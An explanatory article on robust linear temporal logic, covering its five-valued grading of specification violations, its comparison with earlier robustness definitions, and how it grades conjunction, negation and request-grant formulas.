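# Robust linear temporal logic and degrees of specification violation

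## Specifications that stop applying when an assumption fails

Robust linear temporal logic (rLTL) is a formal language for stating what a system should do over time. It has five truth values instead of the usual two. One means that a requirement holds, and the other four mean that it fails, to degrees ranging from slight to total. Tabuada and Neider introduced rLTL in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) as a variant of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for proving that programs behave correctly. Engineers now use LTL to check designs, generate controllers automatically and plan robots' movements.

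An LTL specification often says that the system must meet a guarantee if the environment satisfies an assumption. A single violation of the assumption, however brief, releases the system from the guarantee altogether. Robust LTL (rLTL) addresses this problem.

### The language of LTL

LTL treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of steps, numbered from 0. Its smallest statements are atomic propositions, each of which is true or false at each step. For a delivery robot in a corridor, p might stand for "the corridor is clear" and q for "the robot keeps its distance". An infinite word records which atomic propositions are true at each step. A word that begins {p, q}, {q}, {p, q} describes a corridor that was clear, then blocked, then clear again, while the robot kept its distance at all three steps. Words are infinite because many of these systems, such as traffic-light controllers,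 have no planned last step.

Formulas join atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), and five operators that refer to time. φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Operator | Symbol | When it holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| next | ○φ | φ holds one step from now | The door is open at the next step. |
| always | □φ | φ holds now and at every later step | The corridor is clear at every step. |
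| eventually | ◇φ | φ holds at some step, now or later | The robot delivers the parcel. |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it | The robot waits until the lift arrives, and the lift does arrive. |
| release | φ R ψ | ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or forever if φ never does | The alarm sounds up to and including the step at which someone presses reset. |

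Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021), in *Being Correct Is Not Enough*, write the exact definitions as a function W that takes a word σ and a formula and returns 1 (true) or 0 (false). Let σ[i…] be what remains of σ after the first i steps have gone. Then:

- W(σ, □φ) = the infimum, over all i ≥ 0, of W(σ[i…], φ)
- W(σ, ◇φ) = the supremum, over all i ≥ 0, of W(σ[i…], φ)
- W(σ, φ U ψ) = the supremum, over all j ≥ 0, of the smaller of W(σ[j…], ψ) and the infimum of W(σ[i…], φ) over 0 ≤ i < j

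Since the only values are 0 and 1, the infimum is the smallest value and the supremum is the largest. "Always" is therefore a minimum over all steps, so the whole formula is 0 whether one step has the value 0 or infinitely many do.

People often misread these operators, despite their short definitions. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between LTL and English. Half of the 57 students in one round, and 9 of the 11 in a later one, at some point read "x until y" as allowing y never to happen. Two of 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL did the same. The researchers got 28% of their answers wrong when translating from English to LTL, which is what engineers do when they write specifications.

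### Four patterns

Four formulas built from □ and ◇ carry most of the weight in what follows.

- □p: the corridor is clear at every step.
- ◇□p: from some step on, the corridor is clear for good. Before that, any finite number of blockages may occur.
- □◇p: the corridor keeps becoming clear. Whatever step the run has reached, a clear step is still to come, so there are infinitely many of them.
- ◇p: the corridor is clear at least once.

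The formulas □◇p and ◇□p are easy to confuse. A corridor that alternates forever between clear and blocked satisfies □◇p, because it always becomes clear again, but violates ◇□p, because it never stays clear. In four answers to Greenman and colleagues' questions, the respondent treated "eventually always red" as meaning that the light, once red, never goes off again. The formula allows the red light to go on and off any finite number of times first, as long as it eventually stays on.

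Each pattern implies the one below it in the list. If the corridor is clear at every step, it is clear for good from step 0. If it is clear for good from step 100, then at any moment a clear step lies ahead. And if clear steps never run out, there is at least one. None of these implications runs backwards, as five words in Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *ω-Regular Robustness*, make plain. Translated to the corridor, they are:

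1. The corridor is clear forever, which satisfies all four patterns.
2. It is blocked for three steps and then clear forever, which breaks □p alone.
3. It alternates between clear and blocked, so ◇□p fails as well.
4. It is clear for three steps and then blocked forever, which leaves only ◇p.
5. It is never clear, and even ◇p fails.

Most people would rank these corridors in this order, from best to worst, and Tabuada and Neider's logic is based on that intuition. The ranking is coarse, because a corridor blocked for two steps satisfies exactly the same patterns as one blocked for a hundred if both are clear forever afterwards. Fisman and Sudit object to this and construct a finer scale with infinitely many values.

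### How one blocked step excuses everything

An engineer who wants the robot to keep its distance whenever the corridor behaves as expected would naturally write □p ⇒ □q. In LTL, φ ⇒ ψ is shorthand for ¬φ ∨ ψ, which means that either the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. Its value is the larger of 1 − W(σ, φ) and W(σ, ψ).

Suppose someone leaves a trolley in the corridor at step 0 and removes it before step 1, and the corridor stays clear from then on. Two robots face these same conditions. One comes too close only at step 0, and the other does so at every step.

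| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ever after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p: the corridor is clear | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| q: for the robot that errs once | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| q: for the robot that never keeps its distance | no | no | no | no | no |

□p has the value 0 because p is false at step 0, so □p ⇒ □q has the value 1 − 0 = 1 for both robots, whatever row q contains. Without the assumption, the specification is just □q, which is false for both. Neither formula distinguishes a robot that slipped once from one that is a permanent hazard.

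The order of events doesn't matter either. The formula is evaluated over the whole infinite word, so a trolley in the corridor at step 1,000 makes it true even if the robot came too close at step 0, when the corridor was still clear.

Software builds many of these controllers by looking for anything that satisfies the formula, so it can produce one like the second robot even if no sensible engineer would. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example, an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. It must answer each request with a grant at the next step and never grant both clients at once, on the assumption that the clients never make requests simultaneously. One controller that meets this specification works normally until two requests coincide, then enters a state that it never leaves and grants nothing again. It is still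 correct according to the formula. A better controller drops one of the two requests, grants the other and continues operating.

Bloem and colleagues extended RATSY, a tool that builds controllers from specifications, so that finitely many violations of the assumption can cause only finitely many violations of the guarantee. In terms of the four patterns, if the assumption holds from some step on, the guarantee must also hold from some step on. For ten clients, this requirement increased the generated circuit from 1,072 lines of code to 90,215, and the time to compute it from under a second to almost an hour.

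Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, point out that a tool may also be minimizing circuit size, and that it can do so by choosing a controller that stops meeting its guarantee once the assumption fails. In their example, a flight control system is designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When the 101st arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. The implication allows this because it rules out only the case in which the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, and the other three combinations satisfy it equally well.

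A system may also satisfy its specification by causing the assumption to fail. In the same paper's analogy, a football coach promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one. In its technical example, a system must grant every request at the next step, on the assumption that the environment keeps making requests forever but never repeats one before the system grants it. If the system grants nothing, the environment cannot meet both conditions, so the assumption fails and the specification holds.

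Some methods of synthesis (the automatic construction of controllers) use a stricter interpretation of the implication, which requires the system to keep its "never do this" guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its "never do this" assumptions. This prevents the robot from misbehaving at step 0 because a trolley will appear at step 1,000, but it doesn't constrain the robot after the trolley has left.

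Bloem and colleagues set out four goals for a well-behaved system: "Be Correct", "Don't be Lazy", "Never Give Up" and "Cooperate". Ordinary LTL synthesis meets only "Be Correct". The aim of rLTL is closest to "Don't be Lazy", which means fulfilling the guarantee as well as possible even after the assumption has failed.

### Why a true-or-false verdict is hard to learn from

Having only two truth values causes a related difficulty when a system learns its behaviour. The standard model of a learning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, a reward is a number it receives after a step, and an episode is one run from start to finish. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest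 expected total reward. A formula can supply that reward, for instance 1 at the end of an episode that satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Since episodes end, researchers often use a version of LTL for finite runs. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) explains that feedback then often comes only once the agent has satisfied the whole formula, which makes it hard to work out which actions deserve the credit. An agent that almost succeeded gets the same 0 as one that did nothing right. If the formula is □p ⇒ □q, a reward of 1 can be uninformative too, because the robot earns it in every episode with a blocked corridor, whatever it does.

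Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents on a 9-by-9 grid to visit a set of colours in order without hitting walls or lingering near bombs. With an all-or-nothing reward, none of 28 training runs produced a policy that satisfied the specification, even in checks that ran to 2 million episodes. With a reward that also tracked progress towards satisfying the same formula, all 28 succeeded within 3,000 episodes. The task was therefore learnable, and only the feedback differed between the two sets of runs. However, the grid is small and the learning method simple, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems.

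*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) compares two possible causes of slow learning in a mathematical model of an agent that learns to reach a target. If only a small region around the target gives a high reward, learning time can grow exponentially with the agent's initial distance from the target. Delaying the reward until the end of the episode slows learning much less. If this holds more widely, the main obstacle is that full success is rare, and giving credit for partial success is the natural thing to try.

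Learned policies can also satisfy an implication without ever encountering the situation it covers. In another of Bacchiani's tasks, a taxi that received a maintenance warning had to visit a location afterwards, but every policy the agents learned avoided the warning. Avoiding it may be good behaviour, but it means that a perfect score on the formula was no evidence of what the taxi would do if a warning came.

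### What rLTL sets out to do

Tabuada and Neider observe that assumptions will inevitably fail, because nobody knows the true environment completely at design time. A carmaker, for example, cannot list every road and every kind of weather its cars will meet. Tabuada and Neider therefore ask that a small violation of the assumption lead to at most a small violation of the guarantee. In *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022) ask for violations to be proportional, so that minor violations of the assumption may cause only minor violations of the guarantee, while major ones may cause major ones. The robot that erred once, in a corridor that someone blocked once, should pass this test, but the robot that never keeps its distance should fail it.

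Tabuada and Neider aim to keep the syntax of LTL so that an engineer can take an existing specification and read it in the new way. The only visible change is a dot in each temporal operator, which marks the new reading. Greenman and colleagues found that people already struggle with five operators, which gives some support for not adding more. But giving a familiar formula an unfamiliar meaning also has risks, and their study did not test rLTL.

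The other constraint is that the designer should not have to supply any numbers. One earlier approach compared how often the system broke its guarantee with how often the environment broke its assumption, and the designer had to supply error functions to count these violations. Another, from control theory, required a real-valued interpretation of every input and output symbol. Anevlavis and colleagues object to requiring numbers because it is often unclear which measure would produce the behaviour the designer wants.

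The drawback is that "small" cannot mean "shorter than ten seconds" or "fewer than three times". Its meaning has to come from the formula itself, through the four patterns. A corridor that breaks □p but still satisfies ◇□p has failed only finitely often, which Tabuada and Neider count as the smallest violation.

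## Five grades for a broken "always" requirement

Tabuada and Neider grade "always p" on a word with four bits, one for each of the patterns □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p, in that order. Each bit is 1 if the word satisfies the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. If someone blocks the corridor for two steps and it stays clear afterwards, the word fails □p and satisfies the other three patterns, so its grade is 0111.

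Only five of the sixteen combinations of four bits can occur, because each pattern implies the next. Once a 1 appears, every later bit is also 1. In the example words below, 1 means the corridor is clear at that step and 0 means it is blocked.

| Grade | Blocked steps | Clear steps | Example word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1111 | none | infinitely many | 1 1 1 1 1 1 … (clear forever) |
| 0111 | at least one, but finitely many | infinitely many | 0 0 1 1 1 1 … (clear forever from step 2) |
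| 0011 | infinitely many | infinitely many | 0 1 0 1 0 1 … (alternating forever) |
| 0001 | infinitely many | at least one, but finitely many | 1 1 0 0 0 0 … (blocked forever from step 2) |
| 0000 | infinitely many | none | 0 0 0 0 0 0 … (blocked forever) |

The order is 0000 < 0001 < 0011 < 0111 < 1111. Only 1111 counts as true, and Tabuada and Neider call the other four "shades of false". The first bit is the ordinary LTL verdict on □p.

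For the exact definition, let xᵢ be 1 if p holds at step i and 0 otherwise. Then:

- bit 1 = the infimum of xᵢ over all i ≥ 0
- bit 2 = the supremum, over all j ≥ 0, of the infimum of xᵢ over i ≥ j
- bit 3 = the infimum, over all j ≥ 0, of the supremum of xᵢ over i ≥ j
- bit 4 = the supremum of xᵢ over all i ≥ 0

Bits 2 and 3 are the limit inferior and limit superior of the sequence. The symbol for the graded operator is the dotted box, ⊡.

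### The counting argument

Tabuada and Neider ask in what sense the five grades are canonical, that is, whether they follow from the logic or only from its inventors' intuition. Their first answer interprets □p in terms of the number of blocked steps.

It starts from the fact that the order of the steps makes no difference to □p. A blockage makes the formula false whether it occurs at step 3 or step 3,000. Formally, if f is any bijection on the step numbers (a rearrangement that uses every step exactly once) and σ∘f is the rearranged word, then W(σ, □p) = W(σ∘f, □p).

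Rearranging reduces every word to one of a few standard forms. If the corridor is blocked at exactly k steps, moving those steps to the front gives k zeros followed by ones forever. If it is clear at exactly k steps, the same move gives k ones followed by zeros forever. If there are infinitely many steps of both kinds, alternating them gives 0 1 0 1 and so on.

Since k can be any number, this still leaves infinitely many forms. Tabuada and Neider eliminate k using stutter invariance, which means that repeating a step doesn't change the value of a formula whose only temporal operators are □ and ◇. Such a formula has the same value on 0 0 0 1 1 1 … as on 0 1 1 1 …, so every k above zero reduces to k = 1. This leaves five forms, one for each grade.

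Anevlavis and colleagues restate the result by counting steps. The number of blocked steps can be zero, finite but nonzero, or infinite, and so can the number of clear steps, which makes nine combinations. Only five of the nine are possible, because an infinite word must contain infinitely many steps of at least one kind.

The premise about repetition fails if formulas can contain "next". The formula ¬p ∧ ○¬p is true when the corridor is blocked now and at the next step, so it distinguishes one blocked step from two in a row. Tabuada and Neider therefore give this argument only for formulas built with □ and ◇.

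The premise about order is true of □p, but whether it should also apply to the grades is less clear. □p has the same value, 0, whether the corridor is blocked once or forever, and rLTL was designed to distinguish these cases, so a difference can matter to a grade even if it doesn't affect □p. Ignoring order also discards distinctions that □ and ◇ can express. For example, ◇(¬p ∧ ◇(p ∧ ◇¬p)) holds if the corridor becomes blocked, clears and then becomes blocked again. The formula is true for two short blockages and false for one long one, but a grade that ignores order treats them as the same because rearranging the steps can turn one into the other.

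Rearranging an infinite word can even change proportions, which is impossible with a finite sequence. A corridor blocked at one step in every hundred has infinitely many blocked steps and infinitely many clear ones. The same is true of a corridor blocked at 99 steps in every hundred, so some bijection turns the first into the second.

The argument proves that a scale for □p can have at most five values if it ignores both order and repetition. The logic's designers chose to ignore them.

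### The prefix argument

Tabuada and Neider's other justification does not depend on rearranging anything. It uses the safety-progress classification, in which Chang, Manna and Pnueli sorted temporal properties by how many of a word's prefixes have to pass some test. A prefix is a finite beginning of the word, such as its first ten steps. For the corridor, a prefix passes if its last step is clear. There are four conditions, from strictest to weakest:

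- All prefixes pass, which is □p.
- All but finitely many pass, which is ◇□p.
- Infinitely many pass, which is □◇p.
- At least one passes, which is ◇p.

A word's grade records the strictest condition that it meets, and 0000 means that it meets none.

The test may examine the whole prefix, not just its last step, as long as a finite-state machine can carry it out. This makes the argument more general than the counting argument. The order of events matters in a formula such as "p releases q", and Tabuada and Neider obtain its grades by using the same four conditions with a different test.

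The list omits "all but at most one prefix", though this condition is as definite as "all but finitely many". The classification needs no separate entry for it, because the number can be built into the test for each prefix. If a prefix passes when it contains at most one blocked step, then "the corridor is blocked at most once" means that all prefixes pass, so it belongs to the same class as □p. The list is natural for someone who wants to avoid naming a number, but it doesn't show that numbers are unimportant.

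Later logics have kept the five values. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) combines rLTL with other extensions of LTL and lists the same four degrees of violation. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022), which covers systems whose future can branch, repeats the counting argument. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023), about what groups of agents can bring about, calls the values "seemingly odd-looking" but also treats them as canonical. This is some evidence that the scale is convenient to build on, but it isn't independent support for the number five, since these papers reuse the existing argument for it.

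### What the grades leave out

The grade 0111 covers any finite number of blocked steps, from one to a billion. A corridor blocked at 1% of steps forever gets the same grade, 0011, as one blocked at 99% of steps forever. The grades also don't reflect the size of a failure. If q stands for "the robot keeps its distance", then q is false whether the robot comes a centimetre too close or hits somebody. Measuring the margin requires real-valued signals, which a later section covers.

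A more serious problem than lumping cases together is that the order of the grades can look wrong to anyone who runs a system for a limited time. Suppose each step lasts one second. A corridor that is blocked for its first billion steps and clear from then on has the grade 0111, although nobody could use it for almost 32 years. A corridor that is blocked for one step in every billion has the lower grade 0011, although a robot might reach the end of its working life without meeting a blockage. The grade depends only on what happens in the long run, except that a finite stretch at the start can decide between 1111 and 0111 or between 0001 and 0000.

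The five-grade scale doesn't distinguish one violation of an "always" assumption from five, but the difference can be useful to a designer. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives the example of a robot that must eventually visit a goal region after receiving a signal and must never hit an obstacle. The designer expected that a controller could tolerate one violation of certain assumptions about the environment, but an automated analysis found that it could tolerate five. This discrepancy revealed that the specification was incomplete. Adding another guarantee reduced the number to one, which made sense because the goal was one cell away from the obstacle.

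Anevlavis and colleagues acknowledge that rLTL "distinguishes only between zero, finite, and infinite violations". Like Tabuada and Neider, they defend limiting the distinctions to what LTL can express because existing methods for checking designs and generating controllers then carry over. Both groups also want the grades to come from the formula alone, with no further input from the designer.

The first part explains only some of the coarseness. LTL cannot express long-run percentages, because every LTL formula corresponds to a machine with finitely many states, which cannot keep a tally that grows without limit. But LTL can express finite counts. The formula □(¬p ⇒ ○□p) means that the corridor is blocked at most once, since it must stay clear after any blocked step. Longer formulas can express "at most five times" or "at most a thousand times", so a scale could include those grades and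 still be a list of LTL formulas.

The second part of the defence is stronger, because such a scale would need somebody to draw a line between five glitches and a thousand, and no formula of the form □p specifies where. The five grades are a reasonable default for an engineer who has a specification but no such number, though two words with the same grade are not necessarily equally bad. An engineer who knows that the sixth glitch is dangerous should say so in the specification, which LTL allows.

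### Earlier definitions of a small violation

Several groups had tried to define small violations before 2015, and most of them asked the designer for more than a formula. In 2009 Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, had the designer supply two error functions, one for the environment and one for the system. Each assigns a run a number of errors, possibly infinite, which can never fall as the run continues. As with RATSY, a system is robust if a finite environment error always leads to a finite system error. It is k-robust if there is a constant d such that, for every finite run w,

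system error(w) ≤ k · environment error(w) + d.

A smaller k is better, since the system's errors then grow more slowly with the environment's.

Bloem and colleagues again use the example of an arbiter that serves two clients. Suppose the clients break the assumption by making simultaneous requests at every step. One arbiter grants neither request, so it makes two errors for each error of the environment. Another always grants the first client's request and makes only one. The first is 2-robust and the second 1-robust, and Bloem and colleagues think a designer would prefer the second. In rLTL, the requirement that the arbiter always answer every request has the grade 0000 for both arbiters, because at least one request goes unanswered at every step.

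The extra precision depends on choices that a designer could easily make differently. If a client makes requests at two consecutive steps and the arbiter answers neither, one of the paper's error functions counts one error and another counts two. They differ because they resume counting from different states after the first failure. The designer must also decide how much worse it is to grant both clients at once than to ignore a request.

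rLTL can reproduce the plain notion of robustness when an error is simply a step at which p or q fails. Finitely many environment errors then mean ◇□p, finitely many system errors mean ◇□q, and the grade 0111 covers both. rLTL cannot reproduce the ratio k. Nor can it reproduce a further idea from the same group, which is to compare how many of several assumptions fail with how many of several guarantees fail. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Specification-Centered Robustness*, summarize the group's two notions together. In rLTL, breaking three assumptions equally badly is no worse than breaking one of them.

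Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh (2006), in *Input/Output Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets*, approach the problem from control theory, where engineers often require the total size of a system's output to stay below a fixed multiple of the total size of its input, plus a constant. This property, called gain stability, applies directly to voltages, but symbols such as "request" and "grant" have no size, so the designer has to supply maps that assign real numbers to them. If the maps assign 1 to every violation and 0 to everything else, the sums count violations. rLTL can then express the consequence that finitely many disturbances cause only finitely many deviations, but it does not preserve the multiple, just as it does not preserve k.

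*Robustness of Sequential Circuits*, by Doyen, Henzinger and colleagues, studies how long the effect of a disturbance lasts. The designer divides a circuit's inputs into control inputs, which are allowed to change its behaviour permanently, and disturbance inputs, which are not. The distance between two sequences is the last position at which they differ. A circuit is robust if there is a fixed bound b such that whenever two input sequences agree on all control inputs and last differ before step k, the outputs last differ before step k + b. A circuit that outputs 1 forever after receiving a single 1 is not robust if that input is a disturbance, because the effect never ends.

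Doyen and colleagues considered counting the mismatches instead and rejected the idea. They describe a circuit in which one altered input causes only one altered output, but that output can come arbitrarily late. Counting mismatches would rate this circuit as robust, even though it doesn't guarantee the recovery within a predictable time that some designers need.

Tabuada and Neider translate this definition as "if ◇□p, then ◇□q", which means that when the disturbances stop, the deviations must eventually stop too. The translation drops the bound b, so a deviation may come after any finite delay, and the circuit with the late error would pass. Doyen and colleagues compare two runs of the same circuit, whereas an rLTL formula applies to one run, so q must already state what a correct output is. However, a designer using rLTL does not have to sort the inputs into two kinds.

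Ehlers and Topcu defined tolerable violations by their frequency. Their definition, as *DCSYNTH* (2017) presents it, uses two numbers, k and b. A recovery period is at least b consecutive steps in which the assumption holds, and at most k violations may occur between one recovery period and the next. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues describe a closely related notion in which the system must keep meeting its guarantees in full as long as the violations stay within the limit.

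This requirement differs from rLTL's. Suppose someone blocks the corridor for one step every hour, forever, and this is within the limit. Resilience in this sense requires the robot to keep its distance at every step. The corridor's grade is 0011, and rLTL requires only a guarantee of at least the same grade, so the robot may come too close infinitely often. If the violations exceed the limit, resilience requires nothing more of the robot, but rLTL still requires a guarantee no worse than the assumption. rLTL's grades cannot express k and b, although a designer who has chosen the two numbers can write the limit into an LTL assumption.

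Tabuada had previously helped develop a definition that covered both Tarraf and colleagues' notion and Doyen and colleagues', but it required the designer to supply a cost. rLTL needs only a formula, but it gives up the detail that the cost provided. How much of the control-theory tradition rLTL keeps is not fully settled. Tabuada's project poster *A science of CPS robustness* lists the relationship between rLTL and control theory's notions of robustness as future work.

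### Grading success instead of failure

The same five cases can also grade success. "Always p" succeeds in one of them and fails in the other four. "Eventually p" fails only if p never holds, and succeeds if p holds once, infinitely often, from some step on, or at every step. rLTL does not distinguish between these successes, and for an atomic proposition p it grades ◇p as either 1111 or 0000.

Tabuada and Neider sketch a dual logic that does separate them, which they call a logic of quality. It keeps the five values and their order but counts only 0000 as false. The other four are degrees of true, from 0001 for the lowest quality to 1111 for the highest. Negation therefore turns 0000 into 1111 and every other value into 0000, whereas in rLTL it turns 1111 into 0000 and every other value into 1111.

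Their example is ◇p ⇒ ◇q. If the environment does better than assumed and satisfies □◇p, the system should also do better and satisfy □◇q, and likewise for the two stronger patterns. Their motto is "more is better", which suits some requirements but not others. A robot that returns to its charger repeatedly is better than one that gets there once, but delivering the same parcel infinitely often is no better than delivering it once. Tabuada and Neider left open whether a single logic could grade both failure and success.

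## Computing the grade of a whole formula

Specifications usually combine several operators, so the logic has to grade more than "always p". Tabuada and Neider define a function V that takes a word σ and any formula and returns a grade. V grades the atomic propositions first, and each operator then determines the grade of the larger formula from the grades of its parts. Below, Vₖ is bit k of the grade, and σ[i…] is again what remains of σ after the first i steps.

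| Formula | Grade on the word σ |
| --- | --- |
| p | 1111 if p holds at step 0, otherwise 0000 |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two grades |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two grades |
| ¬φ | 0000 if φ has the grade 1111, otherwise 1111 |
| ○φ | the grade of φ on σ[1…] |
| ◇φ | the highest grade that φ has on any σ[i…] |
| φ U ψ | bit k follows the LTL definition of "until", with Vₖ in place of W |

"Next", "eventually" and "until" apply the LTL definition to each bit separately. "Always" uses a different rule for each bit. Bit k of ⊡φ is computed like bit k of ⊡p, with Vₖ(σ[i…], φ) in place of xᵢ. Bit 1 is the infimum of these values over i, bit 2 the limit inferior, bit 3 the limit superior and bit 4 the supremum. "Release" also has its own rule, described below, and the next section covers implication.

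For example, if a corridor is clear for two steps and then blocked forever, the formula ◇p has the grade 1111 at steps 0 and 1 and 0000 from step 2 on, because no clear step is left. In the nested formula ⊡◇p, bits 1 to 3 are therefore 0 and bit 4 is 1, so the grade is 0001. No word gives ⊡◇p the grade 0111 or 0011, because once ◇p fails at some step, it fails at every later step too.

The rule for "always" produces a valid grade only because a word has infinitely many steps. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* extends rLTL with an operator that applies only to selected steps, such as the even ones, and for this operator the same four conditions can produce an invalid grade. If a word has only three selected steps and φ holds at all of them, it still does not hold at infinitely many, so the bits are 1101. The paper fixes this by reading "infinitely many" as "at least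 one" whenever there are finitely many selected steps.

### Where intermediate grades come from

An atomic proposition is never partly true in rLTL, so every intermediate grade arises from how observations follow one another in time. "Eventually" doesn't create any, since the highest of several values that are all 1111 or 0000 is also 1111 or 0000. In terms of prefixes, ◇p requires only that at least one prefix pass the test, which is already the weakest possible condition. The same is true of "until".

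Anevlavis and colleagues proved that any formula containing neither "always" nor "release" can only have the grade 1111 or 0000. Suppose the formula p U q requires a robot to wait until the lift arrives. The grade is 0000 if the robot waits for 100 steps but leaves one step too early, and also if it never waits at all. rLTL therefore gives no partial credit for partial progress towards a goal expressed by such a formula.

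In LTL, the "release" formula φ R ψ is true if, at every step j, either ψ holds or φ has held at some earlier step. Tabuada and Neider use the same test for each step in rLTL, but the test for bit k uses bit k of φ and ψ. The four bits then apply the same four conditions as in "always". If φ is "false", the test only checks whether ψ holds at step j, so the result is ⊡ψ.

This has an odd effect on the earlier example of an alarm (q) that must sound up to and including the step at which someone presses reset (p). Once someone has pressed reset, every later step passes the test, so the grade is at least 0111. An alarm that stayed silent for a thousand steps before the reset gets the same grade as one that started a single step late. Tabuada and Neider acknowledge that a designer might want to count how often the alarm sounded before the reset, and they suggest the longer formula (p R q) ∧ (¬p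 U q). If someone presses reset, this formula still gives 0111 to an alarm that missed some steps but sounded at least once by then, and it gives 0000 to one that hadn't sounded at all. The improvement is small, but it shows that a designer can make a grade more precise by adding a part that is redundant in LTL.

### Why "and" takes the lower grade

Suppose p and q both fail at step 0 and hold at every later step. Then ⊡p and ⊡q each have the grade 0111. The two requirements together have still failed only finitely often, so 0111 seems right for ⊡p ∧ ⊡q too. Taking the minimum of the two grades gives 0111.

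Tabuada and Neider support this with a general argument about triangular norms, the standard candidates for "and" in logics with more than two values. A triangular norm t combines two values regardless of their order or grouping, never falls when one of the values rises, and leaves a value unchanged when the other is fully true (1111). So t(a, b) ≤ t(a, 1111) = a, and likewise t(a, b) ≤ b. No triangular norm exceeds the minimum, and any norm other than the minimum gives some conjunction a lower value than either of its parts.

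The Łukasiewicz norm, for example, adds two numbers between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. If the five grades are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, then 0111 is 3/4, and combining it with itself gives 1/2, or 0011. Two requirements that each failed at a single step would together get the same grade as one that fails infinitely often, and four such requirements would get 0000.

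The minimum also makes breaking ten requirements equally badly no worse in rLTL than breaking one. Tabuada and Neider accept this, and note that a different norm would suit Bloem and colleagues' work, which counts broken assumptions. Their argument is convincing if a grade describes how a failure is spread over time, but less so if it is meant to measure damage, because ten broken requirements will usually do more damage than one.

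### Negation

Four of the five grades are degrees of false, so "not" should turn each of them into true, 1111. Otherwise, if someone blocked the corridor for one step, the statement that it is not always clear would be less than true. Tabuada and Neider map the remaining grade, 1111, to 0000.

Their negation reverses the one in intuitionistic logic, where "a or not a" can fail to be true. Their logic of quality uses intuitionistic negation itself. *Dualising Intuitionistic Negation* (Priest, 2009) keeps the rest of intuitionistic logic but reverses its negation. In the resulting logic, "a or not a" is always true, but "a and not a" need not be completely false. Priest named the corresponding algebraic structure a da Costa algebra, after the logician Newton da Costa, who had pursued a similar aim by other means.

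On the five grades, with "and" as the minimum and "or" as the maximum, the definition makes ¬a the lowest grade b for which "a or b" is 1111. So ¬a is 0000 if a is 1111, since any b then meets the condition, and 1111 if a is any lower grade, since b must then be 1111.

Let a be the grade 0111, as ⊡p has when the corridor is blocked at step 0 only. Then:

- ¬a = 1111
- a ∨ ¬a = the higher of 0111 and 1111 = 1111
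- a ∧ ¬a = the lower of 0111 and 1111 = 0111
- ¬¬a = ¬1111 = 0000

In LTL, "a and not a" is always false. Here it can have the grade 0111, which still counts as false, but only slightly. Double negation leaves 1111 unchanged and turns every other grade into 0000, so it reduces the five grades to LTL's two. Priest also proved that the formulas made of "and", "or" and "not" that are always true in this kind of logic are exactly those that are always true in ordinary logic. For example, "not both a and not a" has the grade 1111 whatever the grade of a.

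Negation loses information, so rLTL cannot use it to define one operator in terms of another. In LTL, φ ∧ ψ is shorthand for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ). In rLTL, if φ and ψ both have the grade 0111, then φ ∧ ψ also has the grade 0111, but ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) has the grade 0000. That is why "and", "release" and implication are separate operators in rLTL. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* points out that other definitions of negation would make ¬¬a equal to a, but it keeps this one because it has proved useful in applications.

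### Requests and grants

The formula ⊡(p ⇒ ◇q) means that a grant q follows every request p, either at the same step or later. Specifications use it so often that Tabuada and Neider treat it as a litmus test for their logic. Its inner part, p ⇒ ◇q, can only be 1111 or 0000, since p and ◇q have no other grades, so the ordinary reading of implication is enough here. The rule for "always" then gives four LTL formulas:

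- bit 1: □(p ⇒ ◇q)
- bit 2: ◇□(p ⇒ ◇q), which is equivalent to □◇p ⇒ □◇q
- bit 3: □◇(p ⇒ ◇q), which is equivalent to ◇□p ⇒ □◇q
- bit 4: ◇(p ⇒ ◇q), which is equivalent to □p ⇒ ◇q

To see why bit 2 simplifies this way, suppose first that the requests never stop. If every request from some step on has a grant after it, the grants can't stop either. If the requests do stop, the condition holds from the step after the last request, whatever the system does.

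Bits 2 and 3 were well known long before rLTL. Bit 2 is strong fairness, or compassion, which requires infinitely many grants if there are infinitely many requests. Bit 3 is weak fairness, or justice, which requires infinitely many grants only if, from some step on, there is a request at every step. Bit 4 is weaker still, requiring at least one grant, and only if there is a request at every step from the beginning. Tabuada and Neider take the appearance of these notions as a strong sign that their logic is natural and useful.

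It does show that weakening "always" step by step leads to conditions that people had already found worth naming. What the grade tells an engineer about a particular system is another matter. Consider a system that never grants anything:

| Requests | Grade of ⊡(p ⇒ ◇q) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1111 |
| one, at step 0 | 0111 |
| one at every second step | 0011 |
| one at every step except step 0 | 0001 |
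| one at every step | 0000 |

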